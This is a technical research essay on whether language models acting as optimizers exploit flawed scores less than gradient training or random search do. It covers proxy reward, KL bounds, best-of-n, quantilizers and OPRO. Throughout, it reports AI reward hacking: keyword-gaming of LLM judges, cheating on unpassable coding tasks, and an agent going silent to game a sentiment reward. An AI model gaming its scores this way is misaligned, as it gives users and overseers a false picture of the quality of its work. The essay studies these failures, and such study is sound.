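# Do pretraining priors restrain language models acting as optimizers from extreme solutions?

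## The question, and how to compare optimizers at equal pressure

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of existing text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers also use such models as optimizers. A program gives the model some earlier attempts at a task with their scores, prompts it for a better one, scores the new attempt and repeats. The attempts can be prompts, computer programs, molecules or delivery routes.

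Most scores that a computer can calculate are wrong somewhere, and hard optimization tends to end up in the places where they are wrong. A language model's proposals come from probabilities fitted to things that people wrote, so it has information about what a normal solution looks like, which a classical method such as random search lacks. One might therefore expect a language model to exploit a flawed score less drastically than gradient training or random search would under the same pressure. This is plausible but hard to test, mostly because "the same pressure" has several conflicting meanings.

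### A judge that rewards length

Suppose the task is to summarize news articles, and a second language model judges the summaries. Such judges tend to favor length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been fair, since a longer summary can contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by showing judges an answer next to a lengthened version that was no better. Three of the judges still tended to prefer the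 lengthened version, while a Claude model slightly preferred the original.

A gradient method optimizes against such a judge by changing the summarizing model's weights, the numbers inside it, in whatever direction raises the average score. Each step makes long summaries slightly more likely, and nothing in the procedure stops this at the length a reader would want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing optimized models give very long answers where a short one would have been better. In an experiment for *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models trained on a fake reward for the word "absolutely" ended up exploiting it at close to the maximum rate.

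Random mutation copies a summary, inserts, deletes or swaps some words, and keeps the copy if the judge scores it higher. Most edits produce nonsense. But duplicating a sentence makes the text longer, and if the judge rewards length more than it penalizes repetition, the duplicate survives into the next round.

A language model acting as the optimizer sees a list of summaries and scores in which the long summaries score highest. It will probably write a longer summary too, but lengthen it as a person would, by adding another finding or a caveat. That would be the hoped-for restraint, but it would not prevent the many exploits that read well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote an assistant's instructions to raise its pass rate with an LLM judge. One rewrite increased that rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using words the judge rewarded, but the assistant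 got no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual job. Nothing in the loop's history had indicated that the judge was sensitive to keywords.

The judge's score in these examples is the *proxy reward*, the quantity that the optimizer pushes up. The *true reward* is the quality that the user wants. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes it as "the hypothetical reward function that we would be happy to optimize". Nobody can compute the true reward exactly, so experimenters estimate it with an independent measure that the optimizer does not see, such as human readers' judgments or hidden tests. *Proxy exploitation*, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward by exploiting errors in it while the true reward stays flat or falls.

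*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking more strictly. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true reward across the behavior of some starting system, and hacking occurs only when optimization leaves true reward below that system's level. The correlation requirement rules out the odd case of someone optimizing the exact opposite of the goal. But the definition also excludes a run in which proxy reward rises sharply and true reward stays level. Most people paying for such a run would call it hacking.

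The general pattern is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though this wording came later from someone else. Among ordinary summaries, the longer ones are often better, so the judge's bias toward length does little damage there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves outputs into regions that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the correlation breaks down.

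### The loop

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of the loop. The prompt contains a description of the problem and a list of earlier solutions with their scores, in ascending order. The model writes several new candidates, typically up to eight. A program scores them and adds them to the list, and then the model is called again. The run ends when the model stops finding improvements or reaches the step limit.

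The model's weights stay fixed, so everything the optimizer has learned about the score is in the prompt. In one test, models had to fit a straight line by finding its slope and intercept. When the history showed the objective falling as the proposals moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to propose (8, 4).

Two settings matter throughout this report: temperature and selection pressure. Temperature controls how readily the model samples improbable text, so a high temperature should weaken any restraint the prior imposes. Yang and colleagues use low temperatures for small changes around good solutions and high temperatures for bolder exploration. Selection pressure is how strongly the loop favors high-scoring candidates, for example by drawing many and keeping only the best.

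### Two meanings of "extreme"

People who worry about extreme solutions usually mean solutions that are both improbable, in that the starting model would rarely produce them unprompted, and harmful, in that they lower true reward. A solution can easily have one property without the other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents a toy model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs and two different flawed scores.

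| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Suppose the optimizer is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Under proxy A, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, because the good output c is selected more often in place of a and b. It then falls toward 0.10, because with enough draws the rare output e nearly always appears and has the highest proxy reward. Under proxy B, average true reward falls from the start, because the exploit is output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of what the model produces.

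Wahi also ran an optimizer that can tilt the starting distribution only so far in a single direction. It ended at a true reward of 0.60 under proxy A and 0.04 under proxy B. This limit helped against the rare exploit but not the common one. For the length judge, this means that a model that already pads its summaries offers no protection against padding.

Improbable solutions can also be the ones we want. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the shortest round trip through ten cities, it needed about ten rounds on average to find it. The score was the length of the trip, which has no flaw to exploit, so a tendency to stay close to its first guesses could only have kept GPT-4 from finding the shortest trip.

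### Three possible sources of restraint

Suppose an experiment finds that a language model exploits the length judge less than gradient training does. The hypothesis is that the pretraining prior is the reason: the model seldom proposes bizarre summaries because they were improbable in the text it learned from. But later training could also produce this result, or the model could be worse at searching.

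Training after pretraining can also restrain a model. Biddulph and Carroll had three advanced assistants (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) write prompts optimized for exploitable scores. They report that the models "seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking", which they attribute to alignment training. That kind of restraint depends on choices a developer makes after pretraining, so another developer's models may lack it.

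Training after pretraining can also make models exploit shortcuts more often. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tool-using tasks with tempting shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, although the two share their architecture and pretraining and differ only in post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, but models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one coding model's exploit rate on a programming benchmark rose from 4% to 41% over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

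Whether further training makes a model more or less likely to cheat seems to depend on the tasks it practices on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on two models given coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. They cheated 52% and 13% of the time after reinforcement learning on deliberately hackable tasks, but 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after ordinary coding practice. So whether a finished assistant cheats or not is weak evidence about its pretraining.

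Language models may avoid extreme solutions simply because they are weak optimizers. When Yang and colleagues asked the older model text-bison for the shortest round trip through fifty cities instead of ten, its routes were more than three times the optimal length, while always visiting the nearest remaining city came within about 20%. An optimizer that poor would also miss many exploitable flaws in a judge, and its restraint would disappear with the next, better model. Biddulph and Carroll suspect a milder weakness in their own setting, where prompt optimization explores worse than reinforcement learning because it makes a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

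It is hard to tell a weak optimizer from a restrained one by watching its search, because strong optimizers also search locally. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop, with identical starting solutions and budgets. The paper describes exploration in such a loop as more constrained than random mutation, since the model's prior shapes every variation. The strongest optimizers made frequent small improvements around solutions that already scored well, while the weak ones drifted widely and stalled.

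### Three rulers for optimization pressure

The simplest way to compare optimizers is to give each the same number of evaluations by the judge. This reflects the limits on evaluations in practice, but methods use evaluations very differently. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many task attempts to converge as the prompt optimizer did. Stopping both at the prompt optimizer's budget would therefore cut reinforcement learning off near its start, while running both to convergence would give it far more chances to find the flaw in the judge.

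A second ruler is KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized distribution π has moved from the starting distribution π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two are identical and grows as π favors outputs that are rare under π₀. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand draws and only 10 for sixty thousand.

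The third measure of optimization pressure is the proxy reward itself, which means comparing how true reward has changed under each optimizer once they have all reached the same proxy score.

These measures can give conflicting results. The invented figures below are for two optimizers, P and Q, that both start at a true reward of 50 and optimize against the same judge.

| Checkpoint | Evaluations | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
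|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, early | 1,000 | 3 | 60 | 56 |
| P, late | 10,000 | 6 | 70 | 50 |
| Q, early | 100 | 6 | 60 | 56 |
| Q, late | 1,000 | 24 | 70 | 50 |

At 1,000 evaluations, P has a higher true reward than Q, 56 against 50, so it looks more restrained. At a KL divergence of 6, Q leads by the same margin. At equal proxy reward they tie, both at 60 and at 70. The two optimizers trade true reward for proxy reward along the same curve, but move along it at different rates.

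KL divergence is the least reliable measure of optimization pressure when the methods differ in kind. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and concluded that it should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across algorithms. Much of the divergence may come from changes unrelated to the score, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. Wahi gives a minimal example in which one policy has about twenty times the KL divergence of another but exploits the judge less. Three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, and the judge wrongly awards a point to the second. The first policy raises the probability of the first output to 70%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and lowers the average proxy reward to 0.15. The other policy raises the probability of the second output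 to 40%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.013 and an average proxy reward of 0.40.

KL divergence also has practical problems. If a method returns one finished text, its KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that text's probability under the starting model, so a long summary counts as distant partly because it is long. In prompt optimization, it isn't clear whether to measure the distribution of the prompts or of the answers they elicit.

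Comparing at equal proxy reward is the best of the three ways to test the hypothesis, because it shows how each method reached its score. However, it works only at levels that both methods reach. If the language model never reaches 70, the two can't be compared at 70, and the user may well care that the model fell short.

### The experiment one would want

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, argues that a claim of improvement is ambiguous until one knows which part of the system changed, and lists evaluator, initialization and degree of exploration among the parts to vary separately. Comparing optimizers this way means keeping the task, the judge, the starting summaries, the number of candidates per round and the rule for which survive the same, and varying only whether new candidates come from a language model, gradient updates or random edits. The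 match can't be perfect, because gradient training produces an altered model while the other two produce a text, but one can still compare the final summaries. Temperature, number of rounds and selection pressure each need a separate sweep, because a ranking at one setting may not hold at another.

The prior itself should also vary while everything else stays fixed. One way to do this, shown in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), is to fine-tune copies of one base model toward or away from a chosen behavior, so that they start with different probabilities of producing it. For the length judge, one copy would pad often and another hardly ever. The base model should have had as little training after pretraining as possible. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became routine, because earlier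 exposure to such training could mask or mimic the effect under study.

At every step, the experimenters would record the proxy reward, an independent estimate of the true reward, the number of evaluations used, and the KL divergence where they can compute it. They would also record the probability each final solution had at the start. They would run the comparison with three judges: one with a rare exploit, one with a common exploit, and a sound one to measure only search ability.

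If the pretraining prior restrains the language model, the model should keep more true reward than other optimizers at the same proxy reward when the exploit is rare. This advantage should shrink in the copy that pads often and remain in a model with no training after pretraining. If the advantage exists at the same number of evaluations but not at the same proxy reward, that would suggest the language model is searching more slowly.

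## The argument that a prior restrains, and where it stops

The formal case for restraint comes from training, where the prior is an explicit part of the objective. Developers who train a language model against a learned score usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so that training maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here R(y) is the proxy reward of output y, and β is the price of one unit of KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. Write both terms as sums over outputs, add a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

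R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. The best policy is the prior multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two outputs with the same score keep the ratio they had at the start, and an output that was impossible stays impossible.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the score is perfect. But the reward can be unreliable evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model is a proxy with errors that a language model can learn to exploit.

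The formula also shows how large a score advantage a prior can offset. Suppose an exploit has a prior probability of one in a million and scores one point more than every ordinary output. Its probability rises to about 0.015% at β = 0.2, about 2% at β = 0.1, and 99.8% at β = 0.05. The advantage an exploit needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. An advantage of 13.8β raises a one-in-a-million exploit to even odds, and an exploit a thousand times rarer needs only another 6.9β.

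A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also reduce performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a model against small reward models and used a much larger one as the true reward. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to stop true reward from falling, which reduced performance considerably. When they combined five reward models and scored cautiously where the models disagreed, β = 0.01 was enough.

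A language model acting as an optimizer has no such penalty, so any guarantee has to come from how it samples.

### Drawing n and keeping the best

Best-of-n can return an output only if it was among the n draws. If its prior probability is p, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. So no output becomes more than n times as probable as it was. If harm is measured on a scale that is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the starting model.

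*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n's output. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. Earlier papers had treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

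If n is 1,000, the chance that best-of-n returns the exploit with a prior probability of one in a million is at most 0.1%, however high it scores. It would take about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing the exploit at least once. If the exploit does a million dollars of damage, the expected damage per output is one dollar before selection and at most a thousand dollars after it. These bounds need no assumption about how wrong the score is.

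However, the guarantee applies to each returned output separately. A user who runs best-of-1,000 a thousand times has made a million draws, with a 63% chance of getting the exploit at least once. The bound also applies to the distribution the model samples from, which changes with temperature. A word with odds of one to a million against its alternative at temperature 1 has odds of one to a thousand at temperature 2.

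Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the same kind of bound into a design for AI agents called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution, so q = 1/1,000 gives the same cap as best-of-1,000. Unlike best-of-n, which favors the very top of the ranking, a quantilizer treats everything in the top fraction alike. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best available rule when all we know about the harm is that the trusted distribution causes little of it on average.

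That last condition is the weak point when the distribution is a pretrained language model. The model's training text includes spam, padding and cheating, and nobody has shown that the model's average output is acceptable, as Taylor's argument requires.

### Why a loop escapes the bound

In a loop, the probabilities change from round to round because the model draws new candidates from π₀(y | history), with the best earlier ones in the prompt. The factor of n still holds within each round, but it now multiplies the exploit's probability *given that history*, which may be far above one in a million. If the history doubles that probability each round, it rises from one in a million to about one in two after nineteen rounds.

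Suppose an exploit consists of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten once the previous step is in the prompt. The starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing all six at once, so independent sampling needs a million draws on average. A loop that draws eight candidates per round, and puts the one that has completed the most steps back into the prompt, has a 57% chance of advancing each round. It completes the exploit in between ten and eleven rounds on average, or about 84 evaluations.

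The example assumes that the score rises at every step. This is plausible if the judge rewards length, since each slightly longer summary scores slightly better. But if the judge rewards a magic phrase, steady improvement is implausible, because the history contains no clue to the phrase until some candidate happens to include it, after which the model can copy it.

Classical optimizers do the same thing without a language model. One is the cross-entropy method, which Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) analyze in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*. It draws a sample of solutions, keeps a percentage with the highest scores, refocuses its distribution on them and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth, a top-scoring solution can become up to ten times as probable each round, and up to a million times as probable after six. Goschin and colleagues show that when evaluations are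 noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the scores and not their average.

Wahi makes the same distinction between selecting from a fixed generator and adapting repeatedly to a fixed evaluator. In the second case, an exploit can persist in a prompt or a shared memory. Persistence can also help, since a history full of good ordinary summaries may make the exploit less probable than it was at the start. The bound on a loop depends on how the model's probabilities respond to its own previously selected outputs, and I see no way to work that out without measuring it.

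### Rare and common exploits under three methods

Even without a loop, the bound is little help when the exploit is already common under the prior. If its prior probability is 1%, best-of-1,000 finds the exploit almost every time, and the bound np is 10, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The five-output example from Wahi in the previous section makes the contrast exact. The top score goes to a rare bad output, e, under proxy A and to a common worthless one, a, under proxy B. Wahi applies three methods to each proxy:

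- *Flexible optimization* is the KL-regularized optimum from above, with 1/β running from 0 to 20.
- *Bounded conditioning*, the limited tilt of the previous section, is a stand-in for changing a prompt. It multiplies the prior by exp(t·f), where f takes the fixed values −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the outputs a to e, and t must stay between −2 and 2.
- *Best-of-n* has no adjustable part except n.

The formulas give these average true rewards:

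| Method | Setting | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | starting model | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flexible | 1/β = 6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Flexible | 1/β = 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Bounded conditioning | t at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, moderate pressure roughly doubles true reward with every method. Best-of-8 makes the good output c the most likely result and raises the probability of the exploit e from 0.5% to 3.9%, just under the cap of 4%. By n = 100, the exploit's probability is 39% and true reward is below its starting value. Bounded conditioning never gets that far, because t reaches its limit when e is at 11%.

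Under proxy B, best-of-n with the same eight draws from the same prior loses almost all of the true reward. Flexible optimization loses it more slowly, for a reason unrelated to the prior. Proxy B scores the good output c at 0.85 and the worthless output at 0.90. Exponential weighting depends on the size of that difference, which is only 0.05, while best-of-n depends only on which score is higher.

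So a small KL divergence from the prior is no sign of safety. Under proxy A, best-of-8 has a divergence of about 1.1 and improves the output a great deal. Under proxy B, the exploit starts with a probability of one half, so the divergence of best-of-n can never exceed 0.69, yet true reward goes to zero. A common exploit is, by definition, close to the prior.

Wahi states that distance limits how much the average overestimate can change. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M·√(KL/2). The actual change may be much smaller, and the overestimate may even fall. In the three-output example of the previous section, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.280 could have raised the judge's average overestimate by up to 0.37, but lowered it by 0.18. The policy with a divergence of 0.013 raised it by 0.07, close to its limit of 0.08.

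### Errors with heavy tails

That ceiling also requires the errors to have a limited range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine errors with unlimited range. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows under the starting model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential decay in t.

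If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. It does this by producing outputs with extremely high scores on rare occasions. For example, if the starting model produces a score above t with probability t⁻³, a policy that shifts a probability of one in a thousand onto outputs scoring above 10,000 raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same shift would require a divergence of about 10. The other 999 outputs in a thousand are no better than before, so the higher proxy reward comes with no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

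The problem extends beyond KL divergence. They also analyze keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a high threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average grows without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit. Heavy tails therefore remove the benefit of selection, but not the n-fold cap on harm from best-of-n, which holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the scores.

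Real reward models looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues tested them. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a large KL divergence of 13.

I take this as only moderately good news about those reward models. A bounded score such as a pass rate can't have heavy tails of this kind, but a profit or a simulated quantity can. Light tails also don't guarantee that selection improves true reward when error and quality are related. For example, a score might be exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones, with noise that spreads wider than the differences in quality. The highest scores then go to lucky mediocre outputs, and strong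 selection brings true reward back to its average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

### Improbable for people, but not for the model

All of these bounds help only if the exploit is improbable *under the model*. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an exploit no person would write is not necessarily improbable under the model.

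Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to things people write, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they never write. Suppose people never do X, and the model gives X a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the model then has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people.

Their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how people behave, a slightly longer one says that they behave this way until some event E happens and then maximize the score. If E has never happened, no amount of data can distinguish the two, so the predictor must assign some probability to the longer hypothesis, and the shorter the added clause, the higher that probability. An optimizer can therefore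 wait for E and then maximize the score, with a KL penalty that depends mainly on how briefly the score and the event can be described. More training data rules out only the hypotheses whose event has already occurred, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student, and rewarded it for the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The sentiment model scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5, which was apparently better than the agent could expect from talking.

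The agent could keep the conversation silent with a limit of 20 nats, and did so with moderate success with 10. Nearly all the nats were used in the first few replies, because once a transcript shows several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigns a high probability to more of them. The same effect undermines the bound for loops. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts above those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of roughly one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

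The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem needs behavior that is simple because it maximizes the reward, but silence is simple for other reasons, and Mixtral is far from the idealized predictor. The agent also learned through weight updates, whereas best-of-n would need about 60,000 whole conversations to reach a divergence of 10. Still, I am persuaded by the central point that a language model can give strange, simple, repetitive behavior much more probability than its human sources would.

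Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

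### The hacking threshold

If selection pressure first raises true reward and then lowers it, as under proxy A, the practical problem is where to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the level of selection pressure beyond which true reward declines while proxy reward keeps rising. For proxy A under best-of-n, the threshold is n = 8.

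Their theorem covers best-of-n and other selection rules in which more pressure steadily shifts probability toward higher proxy scores. They state that under such a rule, average true reward changes direction at most once as pressure increases. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. With proxy A it rises and then falls, and with proxy B it falls throughout.

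Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose true reward is 0 for the bottom 90% of outputs by proxy rank, 1 for the next 9.9%, 0 for the next 0.099% (the exploits) and 1 for the top 0.001%. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.10 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 30, 0.10 at n = 10,000 and nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-n does have at most one turning point if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Many flawed proxies probably meet this condition, but one with several separate flaws may not.

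Softer selection rules give finer control over selection pressure. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the score has no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The right λ is the one at which a higher proxy score no longer correlates with a higher true reward among the selected outputs. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune searches for this λ, but to calibrate it requires a sample of outputs with true-reward scores as well as proxy scores.

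In one test, the proxy was made to run opposite to the true reward for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, soft selection with a tuned λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In other runs, the proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout. The best setting there was λ = 0, which means not optimizing at all, so softer selection can't make it worthwhile to optimize a score like proxy B.

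How soft the rule should be depends on the scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare exponential weights with weights that rise only linearly with the score. Linear weights limit how much more probable an output can become. If scores range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, no output can become more than twice as probable, however many candidates one draws. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates, best-of-n and exponential weighting typically raised true reward and then lowered it, while linear weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues got better results by choosing between the two for each prompt. Their rule moves toward linear weights when many candidates score close to the maximum, and toward exponential weights when high scores are rare and worth searching for.

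## Searching for prompts: OPRO and gradient-guided token search

Only experiments can show how far a language model drifts when its own best outputs are repeatedly fed back into its prompt, and many of these experiments come from prompt optimization. A loop searches for an instruction that makes a language model better at some task, such as school mathematics. The proxy reward is accuracy on a small sample of training questions, and accuracy on questions withheld from the optimizer estimates the true reward. Other methods search for prompts without asking a language model to write them, using gradients or reinforcement learning to choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so their absolute scores are now only of historical interest.

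### What OPRO shows the model

Yang and colleagues call their loop OPRO, short for "Optimization by PROmpting". An optimizer model writes instructions, and an executor model answers questions with each instruction attached. The accuracy of those answers is the instruction's score. The optimizer model's prompt is called the meta-prompt. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far, from lowest to highest accuracy. It also includes three randomly chosen training problems with their answers, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

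At each step the optimizer model writes eight new instructions at temperature 1. The executor model tries them all on the same 3.5% of the training problems, about 260 questions, and any instruction that makes the top 20 goes into the next meta-prompt. The loop scores up to 1,600 instructions within the default limit of 200 steps.

Yang and colleagues tested several of these choices. Ascending order worked better than descending or random order, perhaps because the end of a prompt influences models most. Hiding the scores made the new proposals worse. They also varied how many instructions the loop drew per step, from 1 to 16, while keeping the total fixed. Eight per step worked best overall, because small batches are erratic and large ones leave fewer rounds to learn from the scores.

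### Targets far from the starting guesses

In the line-fitting test, the loop started from five random guesses, with slope and intercept both between 10 and 20. The table gives the average number of steps to the right answer for three of the seven targets.

| True slope and intercept | Distance from the starting region | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 | inside | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
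| 25 and 23 | near | 19.6 | 26.4 | 12.2 |
| 36 and −1 | far | 35.8 | 45.4 | 50.4 |

Every model needed many more steps to reach distant targets. This shows that the search was local, but it gives little evidence about pretraining, because any method that moves in small steps needs more of them to go further. The starting guesses were also random numbers rather than the model's own first ideas.

The search wasn't always local, either. On a harder function with its minimum at x = 20 and y = 400, the loop often jumped from guesses between 10 and 20 to somewhere near (0, 0) and got stuck. Setting both numbers to zero lowers the function greatly, but the path from there to the minimum is a narrow curved valley. A language model will evidently make a drastic move if doing so improves the score.

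On the round-trip problems, GPT-4 found the shortest route in four of five cases with 15 cities, two of five with 20 and none with 50. The misses were search failures, and the 50-city routes averaged 11% longer than the shortest route, about as good as those from a simple rule that inserts cities one by one (9.8%).

### The instructions it found

With PaLM 2-L, a Google model, as the executor, the instruction "Let's solve the problem." scored 60.8% on the GSM8K test questions, and the well-known "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%. OPRO's best instruction, found at step 107, scored 80.2%: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." On 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L as the executor and on 15 with text-bison.

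In a control experiment that bears on the bounds in the previous section, Yang and colleagues had the optimizer model write 50 instructions at once, with no scored history beyond the starting instruction. None of them beat "Let's solve the problem." on the training sample. With the history, the optimization loop took fewer than 50 proposals to find "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test. So the history led the model to write a good instruction that it seldom wrote otherwise. The experiment doesn't show how seldom, because 50 draws are more likely than not to miss an instruction that has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw.

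Another run used PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning as the optimizer. It found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, and its other proposals included "Here you go:" and "Let's do it:". This is some of the best evidence that ordinary wording comes from pretraining rather than assistant training, although the model was also imitating the ordinary phrases already in its meta-prompt.

Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. Choosing the instructions with the highest training scores can by itself produce a gap of that size. On Big-Bench Hard, each task had at most 50 training questions. If 1,600 instructions all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 90% on 50 questions. Real instructions resemble each other and fail on many of the same questions, so luck explains less of the gap in practice. But luck can raise the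 training score of a readable instruction as well as that of a gibberish one.

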